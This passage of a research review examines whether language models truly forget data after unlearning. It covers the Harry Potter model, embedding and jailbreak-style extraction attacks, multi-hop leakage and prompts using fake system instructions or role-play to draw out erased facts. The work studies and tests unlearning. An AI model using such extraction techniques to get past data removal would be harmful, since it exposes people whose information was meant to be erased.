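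Outside data protection law, courts have gone further. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that a Munich court treated the AI summaries in Google's search results as the company's own words and held it liable for false claims in them. In the United States, a court refused in July 2026 to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, which only lets the case continue, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

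None of these cases involves a developer that deliberately trained a model on false answers. Such a developer would probably be in a worse position than OpenAI or Google, which can at least say that they didn't intend the errors. It would find it hard to claim that it took every reasonable step toward accuracy when its training data contained made-up facts about a real person. False answers can also harm other people, since a false address written to protect one person may be somebody else's home.

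### Compared with "I don't know"

Mekala and colleagues leave open whether an unlearned model should refuse or behave like a retrained one that hallucinates. They suggest that developers first remove the sensitive knowledge, then adapt the model to whichever behavior they want. Separating these steps is reasonable, but they didn't test whether the later training would preserve the forgetting.

Some of the evidence against refusal reflects how researchers trained it rather than a fault in refusal itself. On the 10% split, training the model to prefer "I don't know" gave a Forget Utility of only 0.65, and the sample reply "hh alloof. hopefully." came from that method. Since a coherent refusal counts as sensible, the low score means that the training often failed to produce one. Liu and colleagues got far more coherent admissions of ignorance by averaging over substitute names, without using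 a refusal as a target.

For real people, an honest refusal seems the better choice. It gives the reader nothing false to repeat, and it fits the accuracy principle, which doesn't require a model to resemble a retrained one. Its main remaining disadvantage is that it can reveal the removal, but only when the model invents answers about people it never knew. If the developer trains the model to admit ignorance about everyone it doesn't know, a refusal about someone it has forgotten won't stand out.

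## What outside tests found in the Harry Potter model

Eldan and Russinovich did not consider their own tests sufficient. They compared checking whether a model has forgotten something to jailbreaking, in which people look for inputs that get a model to give answers its developers tried to block. They put the unlearned model online so others could search it for remnants of the books. Within about six months, five groups had published tests of it or comparisons with it. Most found remnants, but they disagreed about how much was left. Several of their tests would probably have found apparent remnants even in a model trained without the novels.

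### Passages that training had barely changed

The first test came from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They had built a detector for whether a text was in a model's training data. A text that is new to a model usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives a very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their score therefore ignores most of the text and averages over the least likely tokens:

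$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in \text{least likely } 20\%} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where *E* is the number of tokens in that fifth of the text.

To find places where the unlearning might have failed, they cut the first four novels into about 1,000 chunks of 512 words and scored each chunk with both the original and the unlearned model. They flagged a chunk if the two scores were within about 15% of each other, which meant the training had hardly changed how predictable it was. They flagged 188 chunks this way, but none when they used perplexity, which averages over every token.

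Shi and colleagues then gave the unlearned model the first 200 words of each flagged chunk and sampled 20 continuations. GPT-4 rated how closely these resembled the real story on a scale from 1 to 5, and ten chunks got a rating of 4 or higher. They also report that 5.3% of the completions scored this high, which may be the same result, since ten is 5.3% of 188. Two hundred words of a scene can narrow down what happens next, and they report no ratings for the original model or for one trained without the novels, so it is hard to know how much resemblance to expect.

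They used the same filter on 1,000 questions that GPT-4 had written about the books, and it flagged 103. On these, the unlearned model's answers contained an average of 23% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 10% for the rest. Some of the correct answers would be very hard to guess, such as Aragog, the name of a giant spider. Others are weak evidence, such as the answer that a dragon guards treasure, because this is common in fairy tales.

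### Ten informal questions

In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) ran the model on a home computer and asked it ten questions. He hadn't read the whole paper first, which he came to see as an advantage. If he had read it all, he would probably have assumed that the dictionary of anchor terms included an obvious term such as "muggle", the books' word for a person without magic, and he wouldn't have tried it.

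Two replies named the Harry Potter series, but one attributed it to Terry Pratchett and the other to Michael Scott. Two more came close, one by mentioning a "harry harris series" and the other by turning the villain Voldemort into "Voldemar Grunther", supposedly a video game character. Shostack didn't count a reply that explained "mudblood" as a slur about impure ancestry, because his question had already called it a slur. The clearest leak came from a later question about a man in Britain whose life was difficult because his name was Harry Potter. The model explained that he shared his name with the hero of J.K. Rowling's books.

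Shostack was challenging the 2023 abstract's claim that the method can "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content," and a few counterexamples are enough to refute it. But his ten questions are too few to estimate how often the model leaks, and he didn't ask the original model the same questions.

Eldan and Russinovich also found "mudblood" among the leaks in their own tests. The unlearned model supplied the word when their prompt described the insult. When Shostack gave the model the word and asked for its meaning, it described a creature with both light and dark magic, and on another try a low-level player in *Final Fantasy XIV*. In this small sample, the model was better at producing the word from a description than at explaining what it meant.

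### Altered embeddings

Since the weights were public, testers could do more than ask questions. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used the kind of embedding attack that Liu and colleagues ran on WPU, which adds vectors to a question to make the model begin its reply cooperatively. They tested this on 55 Harry Potter questions with short answers:

| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
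|---|---|
| Original model, asked normally | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked normally | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 sampled replies per question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best embedding attack | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, attack and sampling combined | 38.2% |

The rows are scored differently, so the last one doesn't show that the attack recovered everything. The unlearned model got credit if the right answer appeared in any of its replies, including text decoded from its intermediate layers, while the original model had only one attempt. With 100 attempts, the original model would presumably have scored well above 34.5%.

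Sampling many replies worked nearly as well as the attack, so most of the recovered answers could be obtained without access to the weights, given a suitable setting for how randomly the model picks its words. Schwinn and colleagues argue that information a model must not reveal should stay hidden over repeated attempts. That is reasonable for a home address, but on trivia questions a model may get some answers right by luck in 100 tries.

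*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that these attacks can themselves supply the text they seem to extract. The researchers optimized the extra vectors until the model produced a chosen text. Producing Harry Potter material took an average of 4.1 to 6.5 vectors in the unlearned model, depending on the prompt format, and 5.6 in Llama 3, which had undergone no unlearning. None of the differences were statistically significant. They then forced models to output strings of random characters that could not have been in any training data. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for 400. The vectors can encode this much text because each one contains thousands of adjustable numbers (4,096 in a model like Llama 2 7B).

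This objection applies less to the earlier experiment, because Schwinn and colleagues optimized for a cooperative opening that did not contain the answer. They also trained one set of vectors on a quarter of their questions and used it on the rest, where it succeeded 28.6% of the time. Those vectors can't have contained the answers to questions that weren't used in training.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, suggest a criterion that limits how much the attacker can supply. A model counts as having memorized a text only if a prompt with fewer tokens than the text can make the model reproduce it. The prompts consist of ordinary tokens instead of freely adjustable vectors. Famous quotations count as memorized by this test, while text published after a model's training generally doesn't. The researchers report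 that fine-tuning models to forget content barely changed the result.

### Compared with telling the model to pretend

A simple alternative to training is to instruct the original model to answer as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Thaker, Maurya and colleagues tried this with the 300 prompts from the 2023 study. On Llama 2 7B, the instruction halved the familiarity score, but fine-tuning reduced it further after only 20 updates.

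Larger models followed the instruction more successfully. Given the instruction, Llama 2 13B had a lower familiarity score than the 7B model fine-tuned for 20 updates, and GPT-4 scored below every fine-tuned version, largely because it refused to answer. The instruction removed none of GPT-4's knowledge of the books, so a low familiarity score alone doesn't show that a model has forgotten anything. Thaker and colleagues conclude that the field needs measures that can distinguish fine-tuning from prompting.

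The instruction also lowered Llama 2 7B's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, from 0.577 to 0.189. The fine-tuned model scored 0.557. Guessing among the four endings would give about 0.25, so a score below that suggests that the instruction disrupted how the model approached the test, and not merely what it knew. Results on three other benchmarks were mixed, with one clear drop. When they failed, the instructed models tended to refuse to answer, while the fine-tuned model tended to invent answers.

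### How much familiarity came back

The most thorough examination is *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, by Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024). They scored the unlearned model at about 0.09 on a familiarity scale from 0 to 1, 77% below the original model's score. Eldan and Russinovich had reported 0.007, a reduction of about 98%.

The difference may come from the judge. Thaker and colleagues suggest that Lynch and colleagues used a slightly different version of GPT-4. The judging instructions may also produce false alarms. When To and Le (2025) tried them with the smaller GPT-4o mini in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, only 28% of the completions that model flagged contained a real reference to the books. If GPT-4 sometimes made the same mistake, the true figure would be below 0.09.

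Lynch and colleagues first tried to raise the score by having GPT-4 translate the prompts into Spanish and Russian, because fine-tuning in one language sometimes has little effect in another. The original and unlearned models both scored much lower than in English, and the unlearned model stayed below the original. This suggests that the forgetting carried over, but the original Llama 2 was so weak in Spanish and Russian that there was little knowledge to detect.

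Two jailbreak prompts modestly raised the unlearned model's score, both in absolute terms and relative to the original model under the same prompts. Adding the opening lines of the first novel or a summary of the series did the same. Lynch and colleagues wrote the summaries to avoid giving away the answers, but the summaries named characters such as Hermione and Voldemort, and the model may have copied some of these names instead of recalling them.

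They also fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three novels. One run used 800 sentences, about 1% of the series, and the other used 8,000, about 10%. After the larger run, the unlearned model came close to the original's score from before this fine-tuning. The original model improved too, and remained ahead.

This is usually taken as evidence that the knowledge was still in the model and the excerpts only made it accessible again. The prompts cover the whole series, so excerpts from three books could not have taught the model everything the prompts test. But 8,000 sentences teach a model many names, and producing names raises the familiarity score. To separate recovery from new learning, the researchers would have needed to give the same excerpts to a model trained without the novels and see how much its score rose.

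### What the familiarity score rewards

Lynch and colleagues then questioned the score itself. Their argument can be laid out like this:

1. A completion gets a high familiarity score only if it contains names, details or themes from the books.
2. The recipe trains the model to write ordinary words where the books have distinctive ones.
3. Training can therefore lower the score by changing which words the model writes, even if the model can still use the facts.
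4. A fair test needs questions that the model can answer without those words.

GPT-4 wrote 1,239 trivia questions for the evaluation. In one version, the model chose between two answers by replying with the letter A or B, so it never had to write a name. The gap between the unlearned and original models was much smaller on this test than on the familiarity measure. In another version, the model wrote a short answer and GPT-4 graded it, and the unlearned model did slightly better than the original.

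The A-or-B result fits the argument well, but the short-answer result doesn't. To say what Harry's owl is called, a model has to write "Hedwig", the kind of word the training discouraged. If the recipe had only suppressed the books' vocabulary, the unlearned model should have done badly on short answers.

The format of the questions is a more likely explanation. Most of the training text was narrative prose, and a trivia question looks very different. An Alignment Forum post, *Who is Harry Potter?*, predicted before its author had looked at any evidence that the method would fail on references that do not resemble the source text. Chen and colleagues later found that the layout of the prompt also matters. When they used the standard chat format and reworded their questions by hand, the released model gave all the supposedly forgotten information they asked for. Without that format, it often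 began its reply with a blank line, which made them suspect that the training had fitted it too closely to one layout. They concluded that the model is a poor benchmark, despite its popularity.

Prompt format could also help explain why the studies disagree. On short questions, Schwinn and colleagues found a drop from 34.5% to 3.6%, while Lynch and colleagues found no drop at all. The two teams also used different questions and graded the answers differently, one with a keyword search and the other with GPT-4. Both results may be accurate for the way each team asked, in which case how much the model seems to have forgotten depends on the form of the question.

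### Reading answers from the activations

A model may represent a fact internally even if it doesn't state it. Lynch and colleagues looked for such facts with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct answer to a question from the numbers a model computes at one of its layers. They trained a separate probe for each layer of each model, using the two-choice questions.

The questions came in an easy version, with less plausible wrong answers, and a hard version, with wrong answers that sounded more like Harry Potter. On the easy questions, probes worked equally well on the original and unlearned models, and were considerably more accurate than the original model's own replies. On the hard questions, probes did slightly worse on the unlearned model. A second type of probe, which finds a consistent pattern without learning from the correct answers, gave less stable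 results.

The equal accuracy on easy questions may not show that the model kept detailed knowledge of the novels. If a wrong answer has little to do with Harry Potter, a probe can succeed by detecting which option belongs in a story about wizards, without needing the particular fact. A probe might do as well on a model trained on the rest of the internet but not the novels. The hard questions test detailed knowledge better, and on those, unlearning had a small but measurable effect.

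### Damage to related subjects

Eldan and Russinovich measured collateral damage with general benchmarks, on which the model lost very little. Lynch and colleagues wrote roughly 50 prompts on each of five subjects closer to the books: English mythology, *Dungeons & Dragons*, the production of the Harry Potter films, *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*. The model's familiarity was lower than the original model's on four of the subjects and the same on the other.

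Some of this loss may come from training labels such as "gaze" for "wands". Wands are not unique to Harry Potter, so a model trained not to use the word could easily become worse at writing about other kinds of magic. And if familiarity measures how readily the model uses distinctive words, as argued earlier, a lower score for English mythology may mean that the model uses those words less, not that it has lost the facts.

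By the retraining standard, the film result counts as damage, because a model retrained without the books would still know about the films from other sources. Eldan and Russinovich proposed repairing such damage by fine-tuning on related material. The relearning experiment is a reason for caution about this, because a small amount of training on the wrong text brought back familiarity with the books.

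### The recipe on four models

All these tests examined one released model or compared something with it. To and Le applied the recipe themselves to four base models, training for ten passes instead of the original two. They used 250 of the original prompts plus the question of who Harry Potter is. They then attacked the unlearned models by adding a short string of tokens to each prompt, which a program kept adjusting. The table gives the share of prompts on which a model leaked:

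| Model | Before unlearning, no attack | After unlearning, no attack | After unlearning, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7% | 15.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 22.7% | 67.3% |

The middle column is the easiest to interpret because it involves no attack. The recipe removed all detected leaks from Llama 2 7B, the model its inventors designed it for. It removed 78% of detected leaks from the 13B model and 58% from Llama 3.1 8B, which still leaked on 57 of the 251 prompts. So the published success doesn't fully carry over to other models, at least with these training settings.

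The last column is harder to interpret. To and Le describe the increase as a sign of concealment, but they never attacked the original models. The unlearned Llama 3.1 leaked more under attack than the original did without one, so the attack must do more than undo the unlearning. OPT-2.7B shows this even more clearly, since it had shown no familiarity with the books before unlearning, yet its unlearned version leaked on 13 prompts under attack.

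How much leakage a test finds depends heavily on what counts as a leak. To and Le count any reference unique to Harry Potter that wasn't already in the prompt, including the name of the series or J.K. Rowling. In one of their examples, the model didn't answer a question about the Hogwarts houses, but its reply counted as a leak because it mentioned the series and its author. In another, the unlearned model leaked the word "Quaffles" when discussing Quidditch, the wizards' sport, but got the facts wrong. It said that all four balls are Quaffles and that each team has four players, while in the books only one ball is a Quaffle and a team has seven players.

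The search also gave each model many chances. It ran for up to 200 rounds, checked a new reply in each round and stopped at the first reference. Suppose a model mentions something from the books in only 0.5% of its replies, and that the attack has no effect on this rate. If the replies are independent, the chance of at least one reference in 200 rounds is

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$$

which is close to the rate for Llama 3.1. Real replies to similar prompts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a high rate under attack is compatible with very rare leaks in normal use. There is another possible problem. The attack pushes the model toward a chosen opening phrase, and the example that To and Le give contains Harry Potter's name. If they used such an opening with prompts that didn't already mention him, the attack itself could have supplied the reference.

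A stricter definition would count only correct answers, which would exclude the Quaffles and the mention of Rowling but still include Aragog. Even that might be too broad for copyright, since a spider's name is not a passage from the novel, but for someone who wants a secret removed, a single correct detail could reveal too much.

### Knowledge of the books or of popular culture

Eldan and Russinovich anticipated several of these criticisms. They wrote that judging a model by its completions could miss more adversarial ways of extracting information, and that token probabilities might reveal knowledge that the completions don't. The results from altered embeddings and further training therefore fall within limits they had acknowledged. The trivia results are harder to reconcile with their claims, because ordinary questions aren't adversarial.

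They also suspected that the leaks they found came from material their forget set hadn't covered, such as texts about merchandise and the theme park. This is a reasonable explanation for "Hogwarts" or "muggle", which many people know without reading the novels. It is less convincing for the names of minor characters and spells. Those also appear on fan wikis, but the forget set included wiki-like entries, so the training also targeted that kind of knowledge.

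Shi and colleagues ran the only outside test that checked directly for the text of the novels. Using story completions, they found close matches for ten of about 1,000 chunks. The other tests covered names and facts that a model could have learned elsewhere. In the MUSE-Books experiment, a model retrained without the novels kept about two-thirds of its question-answering score. If the same were true of Llama 2, a retrained model would still answer many trivia questions, so correct answers alone would not show that the unlearning had failed. But the retrained model would do worse than the original, whereas the unlearned model did as well as the original on the questions that Lynch and colleagues asked.

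## What leaks through indirect, multi-hop and implied questions

Eldan and Russinovich printed two leaks from their Harry Potter model, which included "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools and gave "Mudblood" as an insult. Neither prompt named Harry Potter or any other character. These prompts look nothing like the novel passages used in training, which are usually full of the books' names, so the training may have had little effect on how the model answers them.

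The unlearned model did better on a prompt that reads more like the novels. Harry looks into an ornate mirror in a disused classroom and sees something other than his reflection, and the prompt ends at the word "his". The original model continued with Harry's parents and named them as James and Lily, without being asked who they were. The unlearned model continued with "own soul".

### Five ways to ask for one fact

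*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented family in which Camila Flores and Xavier Ross are married and have a child, Wyatt Ross. Suppose that Camila also has a brother, Diego Flores, that a developer has trained a model to say "Elena Park" when asked who Wyatt's mother is, and that the training changed nothing else.

| Kind of question | What it does | Example | Likely answer |
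|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Asks for the fact in wording close to the training data | Who is Wyatt's mother? | Elena Park |
| Paraphrased | Asks for the same fact in other words | Which woman gave birth to Wyatt? | Elena Park, if the training carries over to new wording |
| Reversed | Starts from the hidden answer | Who are Camila's children? | Wyatt |
| Multi-hop | Makes the model chain two or more facts | Who is the wife of Wyatt's father? | Camila |
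| Implied | Asks for something else that brings the fact with it | Who should sit with the parents at Wyatt's wedding? | Xavier and Camila |

The question "Who is Wyatt's uncle?" reveals Camila less directly. The model answers "Diego Flores", and a second question about Diego's sister leads to her. If Diego has two sisters, the questioner has narrowed the answer to two women.

When someone asks about each link in a multi-hop question separately, they do the reasoning and the model only has to recall simple facts. A model that is bad at multi-hop questions can therefore still leak a fact that can be deduced from its answers.

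The facts a model retains can suggest an unlearned fact without proving it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned a chief executive's title. The model may still retain the facts that this person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions, each of which makes the title more likely.

Leakage through implied questions is hard to test because the questions can be too vague to draw out even what the original model knows. The rewritten TOFU questions in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* left out exact dates, places and family roles as well as the author's name, so a question might ask about "Taiwanese authors" in general. The original model, before unlearning, leaked on only 15.6% of them, so a low leakage rate on such questions is weak evidence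 of forgetting.

### What the new answer contradicts

Camila's name leaks through the linked facts however the developer made the model forget the direct answer. Replacing that answer with "Elena Park" can also create conflicts with facts that the developer didn't change, which answering "I don't know" avoids.

Some linked facts are compatible with the replacement answer. Wyatt's mother can be Elena while his father, Xavier, is married to Camila, if Xavier married twice. But the model also outputs that Wyatt is Camila's child, that Diego is his uncle and that Camila's parents are his grandparents. Someone who asks all of these questions gets several answers that point to Camila and one that points to Elena. They can then tell that Wyatt's mother is Camila and that someone changed the model's answer to that question.

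To make Elena convincing, the developer would have to change the model's answers about Camila's children, Diego's nephew, and Wyatt's uncle and grandparents. Each new answer would require further changes, since a new uncle must have a sister called Elena. If Elena Park is a real person the model knows about, the developer would also have to add a son to her biography.

Methods that relabel one question at a time have no way to keep their false answers consistent with each other. *CiPO* (2026), a replacement method for models that reason step by step, has a language model write each false answer from a single question and its original answer. The prompt requires the new answer to be plausible, no longer than the old one and different in every fact the question asks about. It doesn't include the other facts about the person, so the answer to a second question about the same family could easily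 name a different mother. AltPO's alternative answers are inconsistent for a similar reason, although Mekala and colleagues wanted that variety.

Ye and colleagues tried to remove such conflicts by first extracting a person's verifiable attributes, including birth date, birthplace, education and family relationships. But they define a knowledge conflict as an inconsistency within the false training data, so a consistent set of inventions about Wyatt would count as conflict-free and still contradict what the model has learned about Camila.

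Swapping names throughout a text changes the targets for many linked facts together, which is an advantage over relabeling. If the dictionary always turns "Camila" into "Elena", the targets for passages about her marriage, her brother and her son can all agree. But the swap only covers passages in the forget set, so an article about her brother Diego that the developer left out would still name her.

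None of this is necessarily a failure by the retraining standard, which is less strict than requiring that the answer can't be deduced. If the facts about Xavier and Diego stay in the retain set, a retrained model would be trained on them too, and anybody could deduce Wyatt's mother from its answers. Those answers might even contradict each other in the same way, with a guess at the mother's name alongside the correct answer that Wyatt is Camila's nephew's cousin or Diego's nephew.

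### When the remaining facts imply the forgotten one

Wu and colleagues call this stricter goal deep unlearning. Let *K* be the facts that the model knew, *U* the facts that unlearning removed and *R* a set of rules, such as "if Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child". Write Ω for everything that follows from a set of facts under the rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact *k* if

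$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

There are usually several ways to achieve this. To protect the link between Camila and Wyatt, a developer could remove either her marriage to Xavier or Xavier's link to Wyatt. A set of removed facts is minimal if restoring any one of them makes the target deducible again. Recall measures how much of such a set *U\** the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the best score:

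$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that the model still knows. Any recall below 1, even 0.8, means that the target can still be deduced, because a set of removals that blocked every deduction would contain a complete minimal set.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for the relationships. They fine-tuned four models on these facts and had each one forget a single relationship at a time, for 55 relationships in all. This table gives the accuracy that remained once recall had reached at least 0.8:

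| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Contrast between two models | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

A task vector is the change in weights from further training on the forget set, and the developer subtracts this change from the model. None of the methods kept 80% of the other facts, although each model had only one fact to forget. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact without much damage. Removing the linked facts was harder, because hiding one relationship could require removing more than ten others. Two of the rules make this somewhat harder than it should be, because they treat a child's husband or wife as a child.

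The last row shows the only replacement method in the test, which Wu and colleagues label "Who's Harry Potter". But it lacks the name swap, which produced most of the 2023 recipe's effect, and it doesn't train the model to give new answers. Instead, it subtracts probabilities each time the model generates a token, using a clipped version of the contrast formula. Wu and colleagues tried values of α up to 100 million, and they say the method's recall stopped rising because the clipping leaves many tokens unchanged however large α is. The result counts against using the contrast alone, as Eldan and Russinovich's own ablation did, but it doesn't show how the full recipe would perform.

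Recall also rises when a method damages facts outside the forget set. If the forget set contains only the sentence about Wyatt's mother, a precise method will leave the fact of Camila's marriage intact and score low. The low scores are partly due to giving the methods one fact to forget and testing them on a dozen.

A developer could first search for the supporting facts and add them to the forget set, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* does with the Harry Potter books. Its example is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which anyone can deduce if the model still knows that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both. In the novels they also have five brothers in common, and each brother provides another route, since Ron's brother Fred is also Ginny's brother. Counting each parent separately, there are seven routes with no fact in common, so the developer has to remove at least seven facts besides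 the target.

The study's method finds such routes by questioning the model and reading further names from its internal activations. It then chooses the set of facts that cuts every route it found at the lowest cost, counting confidently known facts as more expensive to lose. The researchers tested it with 100 target facts per model. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B with NPO and a retain set:

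| What the model had to forget | Unlearning score, including supporting routes | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing everything that supported the targets blocked the indirect routes to them but also ruined the model's knowledge of the surrounding story. The least damaging removal was a compromise, and it left many of these routes at least partly open.

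That study didn't test replacement, because all five of its unlearning methods make answers less likely, with or without a retain set. A replacement method would have to choose which facts to change differently. The smallest cut might remove Ron's link to Arthur and Ginny's link to Molly, and new answers for those two facts would give each child one original parent and one stranger. Moving Ginny to an invented family also changes seven facts (her mother, father and five brothers), and the new answers can be consistent with one another.

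Wei and colleagues tested something closer to replacement, though a crude form of it. They took 200 facts from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and unlearned them from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Afterward they asked each model about facts within three links of the target. They gave the facts it still affirmed to a stronger language model, which could use only those facts to rate, from 0 to 5, how well they supported the target.

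In most settings, the measured forgetting fell by at least 20% when the evaluation also counted linked facts. One fact to be unlearned was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's answers about this fact were uncertain, but they still indicated that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. Those facts suggest a connection but don't prove who designed the building, so part of the knowledge counted as remaining is a good guess by the judge.

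The crude replacement method trained the models on random tokens in place of the correct answers. It reduced support for the target facts by at most 18% when the linked facts were left out, and by at most 8% when they were included. Random tokens had barely worked on the direct facts, so the experiment provides little evidence about what well-chosen alternative answers would do.

### Chained questions

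Researchers who edit models encountered this problem earlier. When they update a fact, such as who leads a country, the facts that follow from it need to change too. Two tests from 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, check whether they do. Each MQuAKE question depends on a chain of facts from Wikidata in which one link has been changed. According to Wei and colleagues, this work shows that an isolated change often fails to spread through a model's wider reasoning.

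*Making LLMs Truly Forget* distinguishes editing, which has to change the consequences of a fact, from deep unlearning, which has to remove the facts that support it. Replacement has to do both. If a model has been trained to name Elena instead of Camila as Wyatt's mother, it should give Elena's birthplace when asked where Wyatt's mother was born. Giving Camila's birthplace is the kind of failure MQuAKE was designed to detect.

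Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, turned MQuAKE into an unlearning test by discarding the edited facts and having models forget some of the original ones. One example is the question of where Tesla's chief executive was born, after the model has forgotten who he is. The questions need two to four facts, of which the model usually had to forget one. The score is the share of questions for which the correct answer is still the model's top prediction:

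| Model and stage | Direct questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before unlearning | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after NPO with a retain set | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, before unlearning | 89.1% | 81.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, after NPO with a retain set | 36.6% | 88.5% |

The Llama model had forgotten only about a third of the direct answers, so about 66% of its multi-hop answers would still have been correct if each had failed exactly when the model forgot the fact it depended on. The actual figure was 24 points higher. Phi became better at the multi-hop questions after unlearning. It also improved on multi-hop questions about retained facts, so the extra training on those facts probably helped it with the format.

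Some of the surviving answers may be guesses. Chains often end in a country or a continent, and a model that has never heard of Louis Joseph could still guess from his name that he was a citizen of a European country. Retraining Llama from scratch without these facts would be impractical, so there is no baseline for how often such guesses succeed.

Choi and colleagues tested suppression and training toward "I don't know", but no method that trains an alternative answer. Their proposed defense, MUNCH, might not suit such a method. It splits a multi-hop question into simple ones, lets the original model answer them, and refuses if the unlearned model is highly uncertain about those answers. This relies on suppression making the model uncertain about forgotten facts. A model trained to answer "Elena Park" confidently may not show this uncertainty, although training on several different alternatives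 would help create it.

Chaining is only one way to reach a fact indirectly. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote six kinds of multi-hop question about MQuAKE facts and the Harry Potter books. Their score is the percentage by which unlearning reduced a model's accuracy, so higher means more forgetting. (They call it Forget Quality, but it isn't the TOFU p-value of the same name.) These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

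| Reasoning the question needs | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| None, a direct question | 72.0 | 71.9 |
| Follow one fact to the next | 82.8 | 60.6 |
| Apply a general rule to a case | 76.7 | 63.0 |
| Recognize somebody under another name | 69.1 | 59.9 |
| Find what meets several conditions | 74.7 | 44.3 |
| Rule out the other candidates | 33.3 | 31.4 |
| Work back from a consequence that is false | 88.6 | 26.8 |

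Qian and colleagues conclude that testing only direct and chained questions can overstate forgetting. The results for NPO fit that conclusion well, but gradient ascent produced more forgetting on four of the six indirect kinds of question than on direct questions. Across three models and six methods, at least one indirect kind showed less forgetting than direct questions in 17 of 18 cases, but at least one showed more in 15 of the 18. With six kinds to choose from, at least one would often show less forgetting than direct questions by chance.

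The weak result on elimination questions is easier to believe, because it appears for both methods and has a plausible cause. These questions list a few candidates and rule some out, so a model can answer by elimination even if it retains little of the original knowledge. This makes them a poor test of memory, but the risk is realistic, since someone who already suspects two people only needs help choosing between them.

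None of the six methods was a replacement method. One of them, an approach by Zhai and colleagues that flattens the leading logits, cut the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on direct questions by 80% but didn't reduce it on questions that work back from a false consequence.

### AltPO under strategic questioning

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested AltPO, a replacement method that rewards a model for plausible alternatives and penalizes the original answers. They applied it to Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU's 1% split. They separately tested NPO, its variant SimNPO, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set, in the same setting. AltPO passed comfortably, with a Forget Quality of 0.919.

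A second language model then tried to get the answers out. It put each of the 40 questions about the two forgotten authors into eight kinds of prompt, and when an attempt failed, it rewrote the prompt and tried again. A third model scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer they revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. AltPO's results were:

| Kind of prompt | Share of questions that leaked |
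|---|---|
| Claims of authority or academic purpose | 90.0% |
| Fake system instructions | 90.0% |
| Hypothetical framing | 85.0% |
| Nearly plain question | 80.0% |
| Role-play | 77.5% |
| Text to complete | 75.0% |
| Step-by-step structure | 60.0% |
| Multiple choice | 45.0% |
| Average | 75.3% |

The model before unlearning leaked in 87.5% of its replies, so by this measure AltPO prevented only about one leak in seven. The suppression methods leaked at similar or higher rates: 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO and 84.3% for RMU. The difference between NPO and AltPO was eight replies out of 320.

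The nearly plain prompts are the most surprising. A typical one asks the model to answer "based on your training data" and give the full factual answer. If 80% of questions leak with so little added, clever wording can't be the main reason for the contrast with a Forget Quality of 0.919.

This is partly because the Forget Quality test is weak with only 40 questions. A gap of 0.30 between the two models' truth ratios would still just pass, by the approximation in *Temper-Then-Tilt*. That is nearly as large as the gap Mekala and colleagues' model had on the 10% split before any unlearning. The test also scores prewritten sentences, whereas the attack uses the model's own replies and allows more than one try.

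The leak rate has problems too. The most serious, which affects replacement in particular, is that the judge sometimes counts wrong answers as leaks. One of the researchers read ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and disagreed with it on three, two of which were wrong answers it had counted as leaks. For example, the TOFU author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti has a florist for a father and a game developer for a mother. In the SimNPO model's reply, they were a renowned architect and a respected journalist, and the judge gave this wrong answer a score of 0.739.

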